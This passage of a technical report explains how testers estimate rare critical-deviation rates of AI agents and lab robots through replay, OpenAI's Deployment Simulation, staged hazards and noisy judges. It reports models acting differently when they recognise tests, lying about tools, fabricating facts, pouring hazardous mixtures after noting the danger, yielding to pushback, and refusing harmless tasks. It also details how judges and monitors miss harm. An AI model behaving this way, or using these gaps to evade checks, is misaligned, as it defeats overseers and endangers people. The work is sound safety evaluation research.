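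Episodes are also much longer than the texts in these experiments. If a transfer has 1,000 steps and the policy writes seven tokens at each, the weight is a product of 7,000 ratios. With the standard deviation of 0.1 per token used earlier, no feasible number of runs would give a usable estimate. Reducing it to 0.01 would give an effective sample size of about half the number of runs, but such a small change to the agent may not make failures common. It is probably better to alter the agent only at a few important decisions, such as reading a label or choosing a volume, and leave every other ratio at one. Feng and colleagues did something similar with simulated traffic.

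Some robot policies start from random noise instead of drawing tokens. Developers choose the distribution of this noise, so testers could change it and calculate exact weights in the same way. They would still need a simulator to determine where the movement ends.

A wrong token does not always lead to a critical deviation. If the planner writes "100" instead of "10" once in 100,000 transfers, and a scale stops 95% of these errors before they cause harm, a harmful pour occurs once in two million transfers. But an agent may also build on its mistake, for example by choosing a larger flask to fit the wrong volume. If it repeats a blocked command until the system accepts it, each attempt is another chance to cause harm. The rate of wrong tokens can therefore be higher or lower than the rate of critical deviations, and only runs that include the environment's responses can show which.

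Finally, testers have to average the rate over situations. It can vary greatly, even between rewordings of the same request, as Angell and colleagues found. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B was 2 in 10,000 in the original wording and 45% in the worst of 25 rewordings. Suppose the laboratory's planner has a risk of one in a billion for most requests but 1% for one request in 1,000. The average is then one in 100,000, ten times the target. A tester who measured the risk perfectly for 100 requests would miss the dangerous kind 90% of the time, so it is better to estimate the risk roughly for many requests than precisely for a few.

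That favours methods that need little computation per request. Training a separate copy for each of 1,000 requests, at 38,400 texts each, would take about 38 million texts. Angell and colleagues use one altered copy for all requests, which scales better. For mistakes visible in the plan itself, the laboratory may not need an altered copy. The planner could write six plans for each of a year's 500,000 requests without moving a robot. If a program checked all 3 million plans and found none dangerous, that would be about enough evidence to support the target for the planner, provided that plans for the same request do not fail together too often.

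## Replaying past use with the new agent

The laboratory's planner could write plans for a year of requests because those requests were already on record. To test a whole agent in the same way, testers take situations recorded while an earlier system was in use, let the new agent act in them, and count its critical deviations. These situations occur in the same proportions as in real work and include requests that no test designer would think of. But the record shows only what followed the earlier system's actions, so it doesn't show what would happen after the new agent acts differently.

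### Reweighting recorded episodes

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how one policy would perform from episodes that another policy produced. In its simplest form it is importance sampling with the old agent as the proposal distribution. If the old policy chose action aₜ in state sₜ with probability b(aₜ | sₜ), and the new policy would choose it with probability e(aₜ | sₜ), a recorded episode of H steps has the weight

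w = Π e(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ),

where the product runs over all H steps. The estimated critical-deviation rate is the average of wᵢfᵢ over the recorded episodes. The environment's responses cancel, as they did for altered copies of a language model. This time, however, the episodes have already taken place on the real bench, so the testers need no simulator.

Suppose the old laboratory robot gripped vials by the neck in 10% of 500,000 transfers and spilled 50 of them. In the other 90% it gripped the body and spilled 9, so its overall spill rate was about 12 in 100,000. The new robot would grip the neck in only 1% of transfers. We can estimate its spill rate without running it by counting each of the old robot's neck-grip spills as 0.1 and each body-grip spill as 1.1. That makes 14.9 weighted spills, or about 3 in 100,000 transfers.

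Now suppose the new robot also grips 1% of vials by the cap, which the old one never did. The estimate stays at about 3 in 100,000 however dangerous a cap grip is, because no recorded episode contains one. The true rate could be anything from that figure to just over 1%, and more records from the old robot would not narrow this range. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general, that operational logs alone cannot identify how much such actions contribute to the rate. The weights should average 1, so their average of 0.99 here is a warning sign.

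The estimate is hardly more reliable if the old robot occasionally gripped the cap. If it did so in one transfer in 100,000, the record contains about five cap grips, each with a weight of 1,000. The estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high, as with any proposal that rarely samples a kind of failure.

Longer episodes make this worse, as longer texts did for language models. Suppose the old agent chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. The effective sample size is then roughly the number of records divided by 1.04ᴴ, where H is the number of steps per episode. The divisor is about 1.5 for 10 steps, 50 for 100 steps and 10¹⁷ for 1,000 steps. Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of horizon. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning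 with Structures* (2025), no method can avoid it in general when there are many possible states, unless the method makes further assumptions.

One such assumption is that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) uses it to compare how often each policy visits a state, instead of multiplying ratios along the whole path. These visit ratios are hard to estimate and, like the path ratios, are useless for states and actions that the old agent never reached. Another common remedy weights each step's reward only by the ratios for actions up to that step. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) showed in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, for episodes of fixed length, neither remedy is guaranteed to reduce the variance, although both reduce it greatly under certain conditions. The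 second remedy helps little with critical deviations if the harm comes at the end of the episode.

Robot records often lack the probabilities b altogether, because they mix human operators, scripts and earlier policies. Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFQE*, therefore used fitted Q-evaluation, which does without weights. It trains a network Q(x, a) to predict the final outcome if the robot takes action a on seeing x and the new policy takes over from there. For each recorded step, the training target is

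Q(xₜ, aₜ) ≈ γ E[Q(xₜ₊₁, a′)],

where a′ is the action that the new policy would take next. At the last step the target is the recorded success or failure.

With 250 recorded episodes of a real robot arm stacking blocks, the estimates were off by an average of 7.5% of the true success rate, for policies that succeeded between 33% and 81% of the time. That is accurate enough to help choose between policies. But 250 episodes are too few for the network to learn about a one-in-a-million accident, and its estimates for actions missing from the record are only extrapolations from similar actions. In a simulated chain of five tasks, where the record had few examples of the later stages, the method estimated that the policy would finish all five 54% of the time, when the true rate was 76%.

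*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes learning a model of the environment from the records and running the new agent in that model. For robots, this approach currently seems less accurate. Deng and colleagues tested three video models of this type, and all three were off by more than 50% on the longest tasks in one benchmark, probably because errors accumulate as the model generates each frame from earlier ones.

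### How soon the new agent leaves the record

The simplest form of replay assumes that the rest of the recorded episode would have happened anyway. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how wrong this assumption is for language-model agents that repair software. The experiment stopped recorded runs 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the state of the computer at that point, and let a different model continue. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point, since a model does not always repeat itself.

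After an early swap, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of runs, compared with 6% to 35% of the controls. Only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps came before the first difference, compared with 34% to 39% after a late swap. A scoring rule based on recorded runs predicted failure for all three swaps that succeeded and success for two that failed. The figures on actions are more reliable than this result, which rests on only five cases and on models that solved at most 3% of the tasks. The two models also differed in size, and a lightly retrained version of the same agent would probably match the recorded actions for longer.

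Weighting would not make these records usable, because the old model gives almost no probability to most of the exact commands that the new one writes, and the runs were up to 50 steps long. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) reports that researchers often respond to this problem by weighting single replies, turns or tokens. This makes the estimate more stable, but it can leave out how the agent's earlier actions changed the situation.

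### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Replay stays valid if it stops after a single response. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations. They chose user messages at random from recent traffic, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model checked the reply for each of 20 undesired behaviours, from hateful content to inventing tool results. They used the share of replies showing each behaviour to forecast its rate after release, then measured the actual rate with the same grading model.

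The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The study excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 started from conversations with GPT-5.2. The table shows the best and worst forecasts. Rates are per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

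| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold and tail errors of roughly tenfold. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of the rate of calculator hacking. An operator who allowed for a 1.5-fold error but faced a 21-fold underestimate would have released an agent that deviated far more often than the limit allowed.

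Forecasts were most useful for behaviours whose rate changed. Where it changed by at least half, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7. Overall, though, Deployment Simulation was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better.

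OpenAI's post calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered, but some of the forecasts were registered after the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release by their account. They then improved the method and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the second set, with two later corrections to the comparison figures. The first set did not do significantly better than either alternative. Because the revised forecasts were still blind to the outcomes, they are decent evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it would have worked on the day of the decision.

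OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The laboratory's target is five times rarer, and it applies to whole transfers, each of which may involve many messages. Extrapolation and altered sampling could extend the method to rarer behaviours, but the study did not try them.

### When the coming work differs from the recorded work

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from real use, or because people use the new agent differently. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Differences between that replay and GPT-5.4's real rates come from the replay itself, while differences between the replays of old and new conversations come from the change in use.

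Most of the large errors came from the replay. Without those errors, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users, which they say they have since fixed. They found that changes in use mattered less, but this finding applies to successive versions of one chat product, and they warn against assuming it would hold after a large change in what a model can do.

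Use also changes while the model stays the same. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. Records from the last few weeks may therefore predict better than a full year's records, but there are fewer of them, and estimating how often a rare deviation occurs takes many records.

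The shift could be bigger in a laboratory. If the old robots could not handle pressurised vessels, technicians did that work by hand, so it is missing from the robots' records. Suppose the new robots can do it, it makes up 2% of their transfers, and they commit a critical deviation in one of every 10,000 of these. That adds two deviations per million transfers overall, twice the allowance, and a replay of the old records would show none of them. The operator can forbid such work at first or test it separately. If a kind of work is in the records and only its share will change, the testers can reweight its results as in importance sampling.

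### Replaying agents that use tools

Unlike a chat model writing a reply, a coding agent may call hundreds of tools before it answers, and each result affects the next call. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast, so testers often replace the dangerous tools with imitations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents this way. Tools that would change something return artificial responses, so their side effects remain untested.

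Williams and colleagues tried to make the imitation realistic enough for forecasting. They took about 120,000 recorded runs in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4 for coding and replayed the last turn of each with GPT-5.5. Another language model simulated the tools. It could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services.

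To measure realism, a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 was shown the beginning of a run, followed by its real ending and a simulated one in random order, and had to pick the real one. When the tool simulator had no aids, the discriminator picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of its aids, this rose to 49.5%, which is close to chance. Replaying GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 also gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

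This is encouraging, but a discriminator that has to guess may have missed a real difference. The researchers had tuned the simulator against it over eight rounds, though they also strengthened the discriminator during those rounds. A test on typical endings also gives little evidence of whether the simulator responds correctly to a rare and destructive command, such as one that deletes the only copy of a dataset. The original run helps least with such a command, because the old agent never gave it.

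### What outsiders can check

OpenAI developed the method, supplied the conversations, graded the replies and reported the result. Outsiders cannot repeat the main experiment because the conversations are private. To test what outsiders could do with public data, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent data. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

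An auditor could therefore make a rough forecast for a chat model without the developer's help, but would need the developer's figures to check it. Williams and colleagues did not test an equivalent for robot operators, and they say that public data for agents would need its own validation.

### Evaluation awareness

All these forecasts assume that the agent acts in the test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can break that assumption. Suppose a model recognises a share d of its tests, and its critical-deviation rate is p₁ when it does and p₀ when it does not. The test then measures

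d p₁ + (1 − d) p₀.

If the laboratory's planner never errs when it identifies a situation as a test and errs once in 100,000 plans otherwise, a test that it identifies 99% of the time will show an error rate of one in 10 million. In real work, which it misidentifies as a test 5% of the time, the rate is about 95 times higher and well above the target. A larger test of the same kind would give a more precise estimate but would not correct this underestimate.

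Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify complete conversations as real use or a test. Monitors also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended), and for any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade it.

| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Conventional tests |
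|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Replay does very well here because the conversations are real up to the last reply. The first row measures whether the model can spot a test when asked, which is different from noticing one while it works. The other rows depend on the model writing down its suspicion. Neither measure would catch a model that recognised a test and acted on it without mentioning it.

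There is less evidence for models that control robots. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard, such as a request to mix the contents of two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. Some versions asked for a single answer, and others had the model control a robot arm step by step, through text or in a simulator. Where the reasoning was visible, it suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of step-by-step ones. In early versions, the models often became suspicious when the hazard appeared immediately, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks before it.

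DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the suspicion. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This looks like the bias described above, but suspicion was more common in the single-answer versions, where models also acted unsafely about half as often, so the setting may explain part of the gap. Suspicion also doesn't always make a model more careful. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but then guessed that it was supposed to mix the liquids, and poured.

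Two of the models rarely showed their reasoning and a third gave only summaries, so their low figures mean little. All the episodes took place in text or simulation, so the study did not measure whether a model that controls a physical arm can tell a staged spill from normal work.

### Shadow mode and physical replay

Vehicle developers use a live form of replay called shadow mode. The new driving system receives the car's sensor data and computes what it would do, while a person or the existing system drives. Engineers then look at the moments when the two differ. Unlike a replay of old files, shadow mode uses current data and tests the new system at full speed on the car's own hardware. The new system may have been right, so a difference isn't necessarily a fault.

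Shadow mode has the same limitation as replay, because the new system's actions never affect what happens on the road. Suppose the new system steers one centimetre too far to the left every tenth of a second. In shadow mode the other driver keeps the car on course, so each comparison shows an error of only one centimetre. If the new system were driving and did not correct itself, the car would be a metre off course after ten seconds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem with tests on recorded robot data, which cannot capture how the robot's actions change its surroundings or how its errors build up.

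In a physical setting, replay can show the first action at which the new agent departs from the record. That is sometimes enough to identify a critical deviation. An order to pour water into concentrated acid is critical whatever happens next, and a judge can recognise it from the order and the inventory. But if the new agent picks up a vial at a slightly different angle, testers cannot tell from the record whether the vial would slip. Two robots also never move identically, so testers have to decide how large a difference counts as a departure. Two millimetres may matter for a full vial but not for an empty one.

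Replay can still limit how much remains to be tested. If the new agent would have repeated every recorded action in a transfer, the recorded outcome applies to it too. Suppose it departs from the record in 10,000 of the year's 500,000 transfers and the other 490,000 ended safely. Its rate of critical deviations on this record is between zero and 2%. If in 9,000 of those 10,000 cases it only stops and calls a technician, and a judge confirms that stopping there was safe, the range shrinks to between zero and 0.2%. The testers can set up the remaining 1,000 situations in a simulator, or on the bench with water in place of acid, and let the agent finish each transfer. If all of them ended safely, and the simulator and bench behaved as the real system would, the year's records would support an upper bound of six in a million, which is still six times the target.

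## Staged hazards and the judges that label the outcome

In the invented laboratory, a bottle with the wrong label might turn up in one transfer in 10,000. A year's records would contain about 50 such transfers, too few to show how a new agent handles them. Testers can instead put a wrongly labelled bottle of water on the bench as often as they like. The share of these runs in which the agent commits a critical deviation is the hazard-conditional rate. To convert it to a rate in use, testers need to know how often the hazard arises. They also need a judge that can identify which runs contained a critical deviation.

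### From a staged hazard to a rate in use

Let hᵢ be the share of transfers in which hazard i is present, and rᵢ the agent's hazard-conditional rate for it. If no transfer contains more than one hazard, the critical-deviation rate is

p = Σ hᵢ rᵢ,

plus a term for transfers with no listed hazard. Testers can treat two hazards that occur together as a separate hazard.

If the agent acts unsafely in 10% of the transfers with a wrongly labelled bottle, this hazard alone causes one critical deviation in 100,000 transfers (1/10,000 × 1/10). That is ten times the laboratory's target for all hazards together. To meet the target, the agent can act unsafely in at most 1% of these transfers. Testers could show this with about 300 staged runs, provided none produced a critical deviation. In ordinary work, the fleet would need 3 million transfers to encounter the hazard 300 times.

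Those 300 runs are enough only if there are no other hazards. If there are ten hazards, each as common as the first, the agent can fail in at most 0.1% of hazardous transfers on average. Testers could show this with 3,000 clean runs, 300 per hazard. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% for each hazard separately would take 3,000 clean runs per hazard, or 30,000 in total.

The result is only as accurate as the values of hᵢ. If the records contain 50 wrongly labelled bottles, the long-run average could still be about 63 a year. A hazard that never appears in 500,000 recorded transfers could occur as often as six times in a million, and at that rate an agent that always mishandled it would exceed the target sixfold. Records also omit hazards that people removed without recording them, such as when a technician corrects a label before the robot arrives.

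The agent must also be able to detect the staged hazard. *PREVENT* points out that the distance and force sensors on mobile laboratory robots do not detect small hazards such as spillages or contaminated gloves. If none of the robot's sensors can register a staged spill, the run tests the equipment rather than the policy.

### General-purpose models controlling a simulated arm

The same hazard can produce very different results depending on how testers present it. Alt's SayDo benchmark, published in November 2026, has eleven tasks with a hidden hazard, six in a laboratory and five in a household. In each, the only safe response is to decline and tell a person. In one task, the operator asks the robot to put everything that needs to stay cold into the fridge. The laboratory's records show that one item is a *Salmonella* culture and that the fridge is for reagents.

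Alt presented every task in six settings that contained the same information about the hazard. Two were chat questions in prose, one added an image, and one asked for a plan made up of robot commands. In the last two, the model controlled the arm step by step, first through text and then in a simulator. The study covered 11,480 episodes, including harmless controls and versions with a safe way to finish the task. In the hazardous versions, unsafe action rose from 14% of episodes in the first chat setting to 47% in the simulator.

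The rate was higher in the simulator than in chat answers only for the three open-weight models, whose parameters are public. It rose from 2% to 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from 12% to 80% for Kimi K3, and from 42% to 90% for Qwen3.8-27B. Judging DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by its chat answers would therefore have underestimated its rate in the simulator by a factor of 40. The three closed models together showed no measurable change, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 8, so a modest change is possible.

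These general-purpose models controlled a simulated arm by calling ready-made skills such as pick and pour. Nobody had trained them for the tasks, so 47% is not an estimate for a policy trained by reinforcement learning for laboratory work. The result is more relevant to a language model that plans for such a policy.

In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model had identified the hazard before it acted. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that mixing two liquids would release chlorine gas, then poured them and mentioned the gas in its report. Tests of recognition and planning, such as *LABSHIELD* (2026) for scientific laboratories, can show what a model knows about hazards, but they can't replace runs in which the model acts.

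The average of 47% also hides large differences between tasks. In the simulator, the models acted unsafely in 5% of episodes when asked to empty leftovers into a waste beaker that held acid, and in 98% when a test tube stood in a spilled culture. The benchmark weights all tasks about equally, but an estimate for a particular laboratory has to weight them by how often they arise there. If a laboratory had only these two hazards, the average would be 14% if the first were nine times as common as the second, and 88% if the second were nine times as common as the first.

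An agent can also change how often a hazard arises. In the culture task, the robot causes the spill itself during an earlier transfer. The two GPT models declined that transfer, so the spill never happened, and Alt left out those 40 episodes. Leaving them out is correct for a hazard-conditional rate, but an estimate of the rate in use should include them as episodes in which the models avoided the hazard.

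The rate of critical deviations also depends on how operators respond to a refusal. When a model declined, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. In the step-by-step settings, Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original instruction in 2 of 220 episodes and complied after pushback in another 54. Its hazard-conditional rate is therefore about 1% if operators accept the first refusal and 25% if they push back as the script did. The GPT models never complied after pushback, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless controls unfinished in these settings, compared with 9% to 12% for the other models.

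The figures for individual models are rough. Objects stayed in fixed positions, so the ten repeats of a task differed only in the model's random draws. The repeats are therefore correlated and provide little evidence about other layouts. For this reason, Alt counts each of the eleven tasks as a single piece of evidence.

### Hazards in front of real arms

A robot may fail at a hazardous task because it is avoiding the hazard or because it lacks the skill. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by pairing each unsafe task with safe ones that need the same movements. In one pair, the robot hands a baby a toy in the safe task and a knife in the unsafe one. The main tests were in simulation. The researchers then tried five kinds of task on a physical Franka Panda arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby and an operator at the emergency stop.

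The policy was π0, a vision-language-action model. Chen and colleagues used supervised learning to train it further to imitate recorded demonstrations. They used no reinforcement learning. One version learned only from safe tasks, while the other also learned from an equal number of generated examples in which the arm receives an unsafe instruction, approaches the objects and then withdraws. The table shows how many runs in 100 reached the end of the task.

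| Task | Unsafe version, safe training only | Unsafe version, with refusal training | Safe version, safe training only | Safe version, with refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 82 | 0 | 89 | 83 |
| Putting an object into an outlet | 25 | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Throwing away a cigarette | 33 | 0 | 37 | 55 |
| Mixing cleaning products | 17 | 1 | 29 | 31 |
| Throwing away valuables | 41 | 0 | 42 | 35 |
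| Average | 39.6 | 0.4 | 46.0 | 47.4 |

When trained only on safe tasks, the policy completed unsafe tasks nearly as often as safe ones. It appeared safest on the task of mixing cleaners, but it was also worst at the safe version of that task. In simulation, further training on safe tasks made four models better at both the safe and unsafe versions. A hazard-conditional rate measured on an early policy can therefore be too low for a later policy that handles objects better.

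Refusal training cut unsafe completions from 39.6% to 0.4% without reducing success on safe tasks. Two unsafe completions in 500 runs give an upper bound of about 1.25%. If hazards like these came up in one transfer in 10,000, with each kind equally common, the upper bound in use would be 1.25 unsafe completions per million transfers, slightly above the laboratory's target. But the generated examples came from the same kinds of scenario as the test, and in simulation the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs whose safe and unsafe versions looked alike. A laboratory has many such pairs because many clear liquids look alike.

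The figures in the table also count only completed tasks, and Chen and colleagues warn against relying on the end state. In simulation they recorded two earlier stages, an attempt (the arm came within 10 centimetres of the relevant object) and a commitment (the arm reached a position from which the harm was imminent). With safe training only, π0 completed 33% of the unsafe tasks but committed to 61%. In the outlet task, the model NORA completed slightly fewer unsafe runs than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but committed to more (62% against 46%). Bringing a metal object to a socket is a critical deviation even if the robot then drops it. Chen and colleagues did not report commitments for the physical trials, so 39.6% and 0.4% are probably too low as rates of critical deviation.

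Checking only the end state can also miss harm in successful runs. *SafeStage* (2026) calls these cases "unsafe success" and scores 97 manipulation tasks for hazards at the start, during the movement and after completion.

Other physical tests show how strongly the placement of a hazard affects the result. In *RedVLA* (2026), π0 and its successor π0.5 completed three harmless tasks with Franka arms more than 90% of the time. The researchers then laid a knife on the target object or stood cups in the arm's path, and more than 80% of trials had unsafe outcomes, with ten trials per task. They had chosen these positions to provoke failures, and a knife left at random on the bench would probably cause fewer. To estimate how often failures would occur in use, testers need to place hazards as they occur in ordinary work.

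*RedVLA*'s trials are enough to reveal a serious weakness, since a rate above 80% is clear even in ten runs. Showing that a protection works takes many more runs. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes a program that steers the whole arm away from a hazard. On a physical arm, it reduced contact with the hazard from 11 of 16 episodes to 3 of 16, but that result is still compatible with a true contact rate of 42%.

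Simulation makes it easier to vary the scene. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) builds 66 basic scenarios, partly by adding dangerous objects or areas to ordinary tasks, and *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) generates scenarios from adjustable descriptions. A tester could use these tools to stage a hazard in 300 different layouts instead of repeating one layout 300 times.

### When most flags are false

A simulator can record whether an object reached a dangerous position, but on a real bench a judge has to decide from recordings whether it did. Suppose the true rate is one critical deviation in 10,000 transfers, and the judge catches 90% of critical deviations but wrongly flags 1% of safe transfers. The expected numbers for a year's work are as follows.

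| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Critical deviation | 45 | 5 |
| Safe transfer | 5,000 | 494,950 |

Only about 1% of the flags are correct, and the share of flagged transfers is about 100 times the true rate. If the true rate were the laboratory's target of one in a million, about one flag in 11,000 would be correct.

Good safety monitors have the same problem. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that a camera-based system in a robot-run laboratory scored 97% at spotting possible hazards such as fires and missing protective equipment. That figure alone does not show how many false alarms to expect in ordinary work. If such a system wrongly flagged 3% of 500,000 safe transfers a year, it would raise 15,000 false alarms.

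If testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let s be the share of critical deviations that the judge catches and u the share of safe runs that it wrongly flags. The expected share of flagged runs is

m = s p + u(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (m − u)/(s − u).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for dividing the human-labelled runs between safe and unsafe cases. In the example, m is 1.0089%, and the formula returns one in 10,000.

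The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so small errors in either have a large effect. If testers put u at 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate rises to 12 in 10,000. If they put it at 1.1%, the estimate is an impossible minus 10 in 10,000. To reduce the standard error of u to one in 10,000, they would need people to label nearly a million safe runs. A million randomly chosen runs would contain about 100 critical deviations, so with that much labeling the testers could count the deviations directly. Even if they knew u and s perfectly, chance variation in the number of false flags over 500,000 transfers would leave a standard error of 1.6 in 10,000, which is larger than the rate they are estimating.

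*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a different source of instability. If the judge flags unsafe runs barely more often than safe ones, s − u is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every error. In the laboratory example, s − u is 0.89, so the judge is reasonably good, and the instability arises because failures are rare.

The same paper considers an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the failure rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it by

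λ × (share flagged in the test − share flagged in the labelled sample),

with λ chosen to reduce the variance. It avoids the division, but it can't extract much information from a judge whose flags are nearly all false. In the example, even an unlimited number of machine-labelled runs would reduce the variance by less than 1% compared with the human labels alone.

Testers also have to measure the judge's error rates on runs that represent the ones it will label. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of online content, notes that correcting for a judge's errors goes wrong if testers measured its error rates on a convenient sample and it makes more mistakes on the items that carry more weight. A judge checked on tidy benches may make more mistakes when spilled liquid and broken glass make the scene harder to interpret.

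### Two-stage review

Testers can remove the false flags by having people review every flagged run. In the example, the reviewers would watch 5,045 recordings, about 1% of the total, and confirm 45 critical deviations. Unlike the formula, this method does not require an estimate of u.

The five missed deviations are harder to deal with. If people reviewed 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs and found nothing wrong, up to one in 1,000 unflagged runs could still contain a critical deviation, which is ten times the rate the testers are trying to measure. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 reviews.

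Mixing recordings of staged failures into the judge's work is a more practical way to estimate s, the fraction of deviations the judge catches. If the judge catches 90 of 100 staged failures, the testers divide the 45 confirmed deviations by 0.9 and estimate that 50 occurred. For a test with no confirmed deviations in n runs, the upper bound on the deviation rate becomes 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. The laboratory would need 3.3 million clean transfers with a judge that catches 90% of deviations, and 15 million with one that catches 20%.

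A detection rate as low as 20% is realistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language-model judge of deployed transaction agents caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing. As the paper points out, a flag rate near zero from such a judge provides almost no information about the true defect rate.

Testers can also make the first judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Accepting a run as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced the number of failures labeled as successes. This leaves more runs for people to review, but missing a critical deviation is usually worse than reviewing an extra run.

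Using a second model as the reviewer saves labour but may add little protection. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that estimates the probability that a chatbot's response is harmful. They sent Jev's verdicts to a stronger model when its confidence was below 93%. In a human-labelled test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, which would therefore never have reached the second model. Raising the threshold to 99% reduced these misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful responses, but increased the share of all responses sent to the second model from 19% to 63%.

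Sending more cases to the second model might not have helped. In a separate human audit, ten responses that Jev had confidently passed received a final label of harmful. The second model, GPT-4o-mini, caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. Ten cases are too few for a precise figure, and the human labels were uncertain because none of the ten was labelled harmful by both annotators.

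### How reliable current judges are

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for robot recordings. It tested 13 models on whether they could tell if a recorded attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77%. Models trained to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest of the general-purpose models.

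The judges did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. None scored above 60% on assembly tasks of that kind. The same difficulty arises in a laboratory when a vial is not quite seated in its rack. When the evidence was unclear, the model whose reasoning the researchers examined tended to label the outcome a success, and more reasoning did not correct this. A majority vote of the three best models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best of the three alone. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best model's score by about 2 points.

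*FailBench* tests judgements of task success, but a judge of critical deviations also has to notice incidents along the way, such as a bottle being knocked over. *FailBench* does give a reason for caution when measuring s with staged failures, which can be easier to recognise than natural ones. This is why three quarters of its failures occurred naturally.

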